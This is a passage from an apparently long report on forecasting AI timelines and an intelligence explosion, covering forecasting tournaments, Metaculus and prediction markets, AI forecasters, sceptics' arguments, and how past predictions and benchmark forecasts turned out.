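The experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds in the discussions, despite the prizes for persuasion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6%, and the superforecasters' as 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome is remote. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

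People who predicted others' views best gave lower estimates of risk. This could mean that better forecasters are less worried, or only that people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess what others think. In the second case, the result is not evidence about the risk.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their scores so far therefore give little reason to prefer 2060 to 2046.

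### Metaculus and prediction markets

Unlike a tournament, Metaculus runs continuously, and anyone can forecast on its open questions and revise their forecasts. The site scores forecasters in points and combines their forecasts into a community prediction. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet money. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading.

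This incentive weakens as the deadline moves further away. If a saver can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 14 years is worth only 58 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest, the contract's price will imply a 58% chance of an event that is certain. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to upend the economy also has little reason to lock up money until afterwards.

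Metaculus has two main questions about general AI. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and explore the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, answer exam questions at an expert level, program well, and use a robot to assemble a model car from instructions. A system could pass either test without being able to design a better AI system, and one that can do AI research could fail the stronger test because it has no robot.

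The community's median dates for both questions have moved much earlier. The table combines figures from Hadshar, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the newsletter article *AGI Timelines*.

| When people forecast | Median for weaker version | Median for stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | 2060 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2026 | 2027 | 2031 |

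The stronger version's date moved 29 years earlier in about six years. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not expect their next revision to go in a particular direction, because if they did, they should make it now. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the crowd reacted too slowly to progress in AI, though a few real surprises, such as ChatGPT, could also produce such a run. Dates have sometimes moved later too. The weaker version's median once reached January 2026, and that month passed with the question still open.

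In February 2026, a quarter of the forecasts for the stronger version fell in 2027 or earlier. Sarma and colleagues reported early that year that prediction markets gave somewhat later dates, with central estimates in the 2030s. They also found that Metaculus forecasts had moved from about fifty years away to about five, even where the question's rules require robotics.

### AI systems as forecasters

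The best-scoring forecasters may now be AI systems. An AI forecaster is usually a large language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, make several estimates and combine them. When Scott Alexander tried one for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with people on a test called ForecastBench. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026 the institute had announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically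 indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from people who had made their forecasts in July 2024, working mostly alone. It also noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been given, and if a model copies the market price, its score measures the crowd's skill.

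Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, followed up this second objection by comparing 527 forecasters with the market price that ForecastBench had shown them. 442 of them did significantly worse than if they had copied the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing better. So the two may well be equally good on these questions, but neither added much to the information already in the prices.

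Metaculus avoids the outdated comparison by giving current professionals and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed its team of professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 over the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Luck plays a large part in who wins a cup, because each has only about fifty questions, but the bots' improvement across these competitions is too consistent to be luck.

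Some human forecasters have changed their minds as a result. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that the models are now close.

### From months to decades

The optimistic view is that good forecasting depends on general habits that still work beyond a year, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, considering opposing arguments, and changing a probability by the right amount when news arrives. Some long-range questions may also be easier than they look. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports results, which leagues try hard to keep uncertain, with the question of whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics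 well enough might answer the jobs question with near certainty.

AI forecasters could also let researchers test long-range skill without waiting decades for results. In what Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes as the ideal experiment, researchers would remove everything a model knows about recent decades, ask it to predict them, and score its predictions immediately. They can't do this with a person. The article cites only one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, and its forecasters were human.

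*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock himself co-wrote, calls forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Superforecasters improved by learning, month after month, where they had gone wrong, and nobody has had that kind of practice with forecasts that look decades ahead.

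Skilled forecasters have also been unusually bad at predicting AI progress, even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

Forecasters disagree about how much such misses should count. If a person gives ten milestones a 5% chance each and all ten happen, the odds against it are about ten trillion to one if the milestones are independent. If all ten depend on one fact, such as whether larger models keep improving, the odds are only 19 to one, and the forecaster has made one mistake instead of ten. An explanation less favorable to the forecasters is that starting from past frequencies works on most subjects but fails on this one. People who reasoned from a big idea about scaling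 computation did better, although Tetlock's research had found that people with one big idea usually do worse.

An intelligence explosion would be the extreme case, since the argument for it is that the past will stop being a guide. Alexander's test question shows how the prospect of one can affect a forecast about something else. He asked for the chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring only if they did not all make the same assumption. The system that gave 7% wrote that halving the rate would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration".

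## The case against trusting any long-range forecast

Visionaries, survey teams, modellers and superforecasters disagree about when an intelligence explosion might come, but they all assume that people can usefully forecast technology decades ahead. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists doubt this. If they are right, one forecaster's 2060 and another's 2027 are both guesses.

### What technical knowledge leaves open

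Governments tend to defer to AI experts on these questions. Fisher and Severini think this deference is misplaced because the dispute rests on beliefs about history and technological change that knowledge of AI systems cannot settle. They sort the participants into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form.

| Camp | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society | AI will probably transform society if certain conditions hold |
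| Sceptics | Nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions, or such predictions deserve little attention | Long-range prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong rates or models |

Weak sceptics also make forecasts, which can be just as wrong. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at around 92%.

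Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labor. They gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They admit that almost any list of ten gives a low probability (ten steps at 90% each give 35%). Their list also includes cheap robots, which an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory might not need. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions, yet his estimate was far below those of many colleagues in both fields. That fits Fisher and Severini's claim that expertise does not settle the matter.

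They trace the disagreement to three questions:

1. Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and could they tell if they had?
2. Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or stall?

On the last of these, Fisher and Severini say that growth feeds on itself if innovations ease further innovation faster than new bottlenecks appear, and otherwise stalls. They say that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions, and that a transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all of them.

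This objection is strong against anyone who calls an intelligence explosion inevitable, but weaker against someone who gives it a probability. A machine that designed better AI systems could start the process whether or not philosophers agreed to call it intelligent, and researchers can measure how much design work machines do. They can also partly measure whether AI research speeds up as AI systems take it over. The objection counts most against forecasts that rely on technical standing alone, which is why Fisher and Severini distrust Bostrom's use of surveys.

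Strong sceptics decline to give a date. The last chapter of the philosopher Margaret Boden's 2018 introduction to AI is about the Singularity. According to Fisher and Severini, she spent most of it on obstacles that believers had failed to understand, and she doubted both that the Singularity would happen and that such long-term thinking was useful. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his 2024 analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years and was sceptical of longer-term forecasts of what AI might do for research.

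A ten-year limit kept the Singularity out of the analysis when its best-known date was 2045. Counted from 2024, however, the limit runs to 2034, and several forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher well before then. The limit gives no reason to dismiss these forecasts, so a sceptic has to argue about the evidence on AI research itself.

### No past cases, no theory, no scored skill

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what could justify a forecaster's probability to someone who doubts it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay, they consider past cases, theory and the forecaster's record. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

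Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it. This objection applies to every method of forecasting an intelligence explosion. Even METR's trend, which is based on real measurements, comes from a period when people did most of the research, and forecasters have to extend it into a period when people no longer do.

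A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use physics to estimate the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. They think the assumption that AI needs about as much computation as a brain is far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. The lack of theory is a more serious problem for surveys than for explicit models, because researchers can at least check a model's inputs.

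Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust a forecast of a rare event that has neither past cases nor theory behind it. Suppose the true chances of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true chance, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. For an event whose true chance *p* is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all events, the difference is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. By their estimate, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks for a whole career with no noticeable effect on their score.

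The figure of a trillion assumes that F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question were also about an event with a less than 1% chance of happening, about 800 would be enough. A large tournament could include that many, but only about rare events of familiar kinds.

This problem matters for forecasts of extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and we cannot tell from track records of ordinary length which group judges small risks better. The problem matters little when a forecast gives a superhuman AI researcher roughly even odds of arriving in 2027.

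Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted earlier AI milestones well will probably predict later ones well, but they object that the criteria for many milestones are too narrow. In 2024 the Metaculus community put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the rules required only good answers to graduate exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

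### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. New methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and organisations and laws have to adjust, and each step has its own speed limit. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

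The *AI 2027* team disputes this picture in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They point to doctors who check treatment plans with a chatbot and lawyers who quietly use one, without waiting for institutional approval. These cases show that individuals can adopt AI quickly, but they are weaker evidence that hospitals or courts have reorganised around it, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview published by Persuasion, Narayanan still expected the process to take decades.

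A reader could accept all of this and still expect an intelligence explosion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their slow timetable doesn't require AI capabilities to stop improving. It would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many of the limits, such as regulation and the time that experiments on people take, lie outside the systems. They also believe that AI researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but that claim needs its own evidence. The argument about slow adoption counts against any forecast of economic upheaval, but hardly against forecasts of capability.

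Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI capabilities easier to predict than their social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say most of its predictions about society were wrong about the direction of change.

They also predicted, without setting a deadline, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. So far AI systems have roughly drawn level with professional forecasters, which is compatible with the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead would refute it.

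### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sociologists of expectations, who study how beliefs about a technology shape its development, point out that a technology forecast, unlike an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, can affect whether it comes true. It may attract money, talent and rivals, and so help to bring about what it predicts, or it may alarm people into preventing it. This is usually called reflexivity.

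Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about the chips of his day. Chipmakers then planned by it, since any company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to do the same or fall behind. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmap, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate research and spending years ahead.

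Anyone who extrapolated Moore's law in 1994 was right partly because the industry was using the same extrapolation as its plan. The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that technologies follow smooth curves when nobody is planning for them to. Belief in the law was also not enough to keep it going, because each doubling took more research effort than the last and transistors cannot shrink forever.

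Fisher and Severini see the same process in AI. They argue that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. But an alarming forecast can also lead governments to intervene, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that regulation would derail progress before 2043. They reason that people who saw capable machines getting cheaper would fear for their jobs, and that governments would respond.

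Reflexivity makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret. If a warning persuades governments to slow AI development, it will look like a mistake, while a boast that sets off a race may look like foresight. This problem can arise with any forecasting method, as long as influential people believe the forecast. Henry Adams's date of 1921 probably didn't affect anyone's spending, but the head of an AI company can spend billions of dollars on making a prediction come true. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating their conditions, as Lifland and colleagues did when they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

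### Why people forecast anyway

Someone who refuses to forecast usually still acts as though the future will resemble the present. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, the two answered that it would be much like 2025. That is also a forecast, and a bold one if the team's evidence is good. In their essay on extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor also asserted that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader commented that uncertainty should apply equally to claims on both sides.

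Their defence is that the burden of proof isn't equal. A government that restricts what people may build owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. This is a sound argument about when a state may use its power, but it does not show that slow change is more likely than fast change. It also offers little help to an investor or a student choosing a career, who must act on some expectation about the future. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities, unlike vague worries, let others keep track of who has been right.

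The mathematician David Sumpter raised a more basic objection in a 2013 guest post on the statistician Olle Häggström's blog. Scientists build models, test them against data and revise them. Sumpter thought that people who talked about an intelligence explosion did none of this, and he called such talk nonsense. He also compared an intelligence explosion with a much more modest goal, a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over.

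Häggström, who was agnostic about whether an explosion would happen, replied the next day in *No nonsense* (2013). He wrote that climate scientists make claims about the year 2100, which nobody can test directly, by deducing them from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Claims about an intelligence explosion could be scientific in the same way, though with far weaker support. He took the robot comparison to imply that a much harder task must be much less probable, and gave his own running as a counterexample. He had finished all 16 half marathons he had started in Gothenburg. He put his chance of completing the next at 0.97 and of completing its first 500 metres at 0.995, although the whole race is many times harder.

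Sumpter answered in the comments that he had never called an explosion unlikely. He could predict Häggström's race because he had a tested model of runners. For machine intelligence he could imagine many plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, and had no data to choose between them.

Häggström was right that the subject can be studied scientifically, though that work had barely started in 2013, as Sumpter said. Researchers have since begun to collect the missing data on how long a task AI systems can complete and how much they speed up programmers. However, whether the AI Futures Model produces an explosion depends partly on guesses, so Sumpter's complaint is weaker than it was but still valid.

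Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose a way to use forecasts without believing any particular date. Governments could treat AI forecasts as scenarios and prepare for those that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Some measures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are worthwhile whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only if it arrives soon, and for those the team wants governments to agree in advance on what would change their plans. One trigger it suggests is evidence that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

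This approach reduces the need for probabilities but can't remove it. Somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to pay for, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that an alien invasion is also serious and hard to cope with. Preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues note that hasty rules could favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also concede that if the earliest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. A government deciding whether to act this year or build expertise over the next ten years still has to judge how likely those forecasts are to be right.

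## How past forecasts turned out

Earlier forecasts give some help in judging whom to believe. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasts about test scores, mathematical problems and company revenue also have known outcomes. Almost every forecast of an intelligence explosion itself is still open, apart from several by Good.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

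Armstrong and Sotala, two researchers who studied the risks of advanced AI, went through a database of 257 predictions from literature going back to 1950 for their 2012 paper *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They found that 95 of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave with a 50% probability, or the median expert's date in a survey. When someone had dated only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unadjusted. He also had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or a deadline thirty years away.

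The predicted dates for AI differed by decades, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala compared the 62 predictions from experts with the 33 from non-experts and found them similar. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39%) of the others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the forecasts.

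A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make today's work seem important, but far enough off that the forecaster will probably have changed jobs before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the more cynical idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The idea failed the test. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

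The cluster does not prove that recent predictions are wrong. Even if every earlier generation wrongly predicted that AI was twenty years away, a later one could make the same prediction and be right. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026–2035, and most of that period is still to come.

### When experts do well

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because psychologists who study expertise have found that skill depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when what they judge stays the same, when similar cases recur, when they can split the problem into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive is judging a unique event with no agreed method, and may never get feedback. The only condition in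 their favour is that everybody expects errors.

A forecaster can improve those conditions by breaking the problem down, making interim predictions and building a model. Simple models built from experts' own criteria often predict better than the experts do.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and managers are often quite good at predicting it, at least for projects they are not working on themselves. Insight requires a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom even try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Anyone who predicts AI from the growth of computing power assumes that grind is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that many such forecasters never argued for this assumption.

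### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts looked alike rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, and 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently compared people who relied on expert intuition with people who gave other reasons, and Kurzweil and Good were in both groups. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public. By then he and Armstrong had repeated the finding in a second paper.

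Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual occupations.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data with 65 entries, after the removal of duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers on general intelligence and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups do differ, though the numbers in each are small. Both dates are still in the future, so we can't yet tell which group is more accurate.

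Famous predictions also give readers the impression that specialists expect earlier dates than they do. AI Impacts found that dates people volunteered in public tended to be about ten years earlier than those similar people gave in surveys, presumably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

### Early predictions in their original wording

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that AI researchers were optimistic about human-level machines from 1956 to 1973, but less so than later writers claimed. Sceptics often cite this history, saying that researchers have been promising such machines since the field began.

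The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service, so he probably did not mean that machines would replace everyone. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did predict in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

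Good's forecasts look worse taken together than his cautious 1965 statement does alone. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989, and he expected an explosion once such a machine could design a better one. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. These are the clearest resolved forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and they were all too early.

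The computer scientists whom Donald Michie polled in 1972 were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, thought they would take more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half of the respondents were too early.

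Credentials were no guide to accuracy either. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped for a significant advance in one summer on machines that could use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They were badly wrong, although a careful reader would have trusted them because they knew computers better than almost anyone, had broken the problem into parts and had already built working systems.

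In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that optimism about AI would fade and that machines would struggle with ambiguity and context. He was right, and for the right reasons, but he went too far in concluding that digital computers might be close to their limits. Armstrong and colleagues admit that readers in 1965 had good reasons to dismiss him and that most outsiders who contradict a field are mistaken, so they recommend less confidence in both experts and outsiders.

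### Kurzweil's marks

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s about the year 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that other people often repeat the resulting figure of 86% accuracy.

Outside assessors disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 judgements. The volunteers used a generous standard, counting anything that had come true by 2011 as correct. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results from a second group on the volunteer website Youtopia, where the order was not randomised. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later assessment of the same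 book's predictions for 2019.

| Assessor | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Later assessors | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil put another 12% in a "partially correct" category, and the outside assessors could not decide about roughly a tenth of the statements.

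Vague wording explains much of the difference. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this as true because people carry phones in shirt pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. A reader who had imagined computers sewn into jackets would mark it false. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and counts this as true because makers of image sensors stacked their circuits, though he concedes that most other chips did not yet work that way. He predicted only that "there will be" displays that project images onto the eye, so a few military devices are enough to make this true. Kurzweil settles nearly every doubt in his own favour, though one could defend any of these readings.

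Armstrong and colleagues were still impressed by 42%, because many of Kurzweil's statements were specific and few people in 1999 could have done as well. They thought the result supported his model of exponential growth in computing more than his personal judgement, because he graded his own forecasts too generously to learn much from his misses. The results for 2019 fit that view. The failed predictions included a fully convincing artificial sense of touch and phone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images, which depended on people wanting the products as well as on faster chips. In the 1980s he had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

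### Test scores and medals

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. That year the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. In a second contest, for 2023, the forecasters' predictions were again too low. Sarma and colleagues add that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated across these contests, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind had the largest errors. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

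The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to four outcomes that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
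| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The four outcomes are closely related, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four, but it concerns the subject that matters most to this report.

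The same people expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it is, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the second rule.

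People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. The website AI Digest asked its readers for forecasts of AI progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the typical AI researcher did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
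|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

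The benchmark forecasts were fairly close, with some too high and others too low. Revenue was almost double the forecast. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the question, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Professional panels still underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% success on METR's test by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months left in the year.

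### Famous open problems

In 2025 the same panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes the question. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026, so the 2030 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the 2040 forecast gets 0.16. The second score is respectable, although the event came 14 years before the deadline.

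On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that forecasters were still predicting 2035 for the full proof one week before it appeared.

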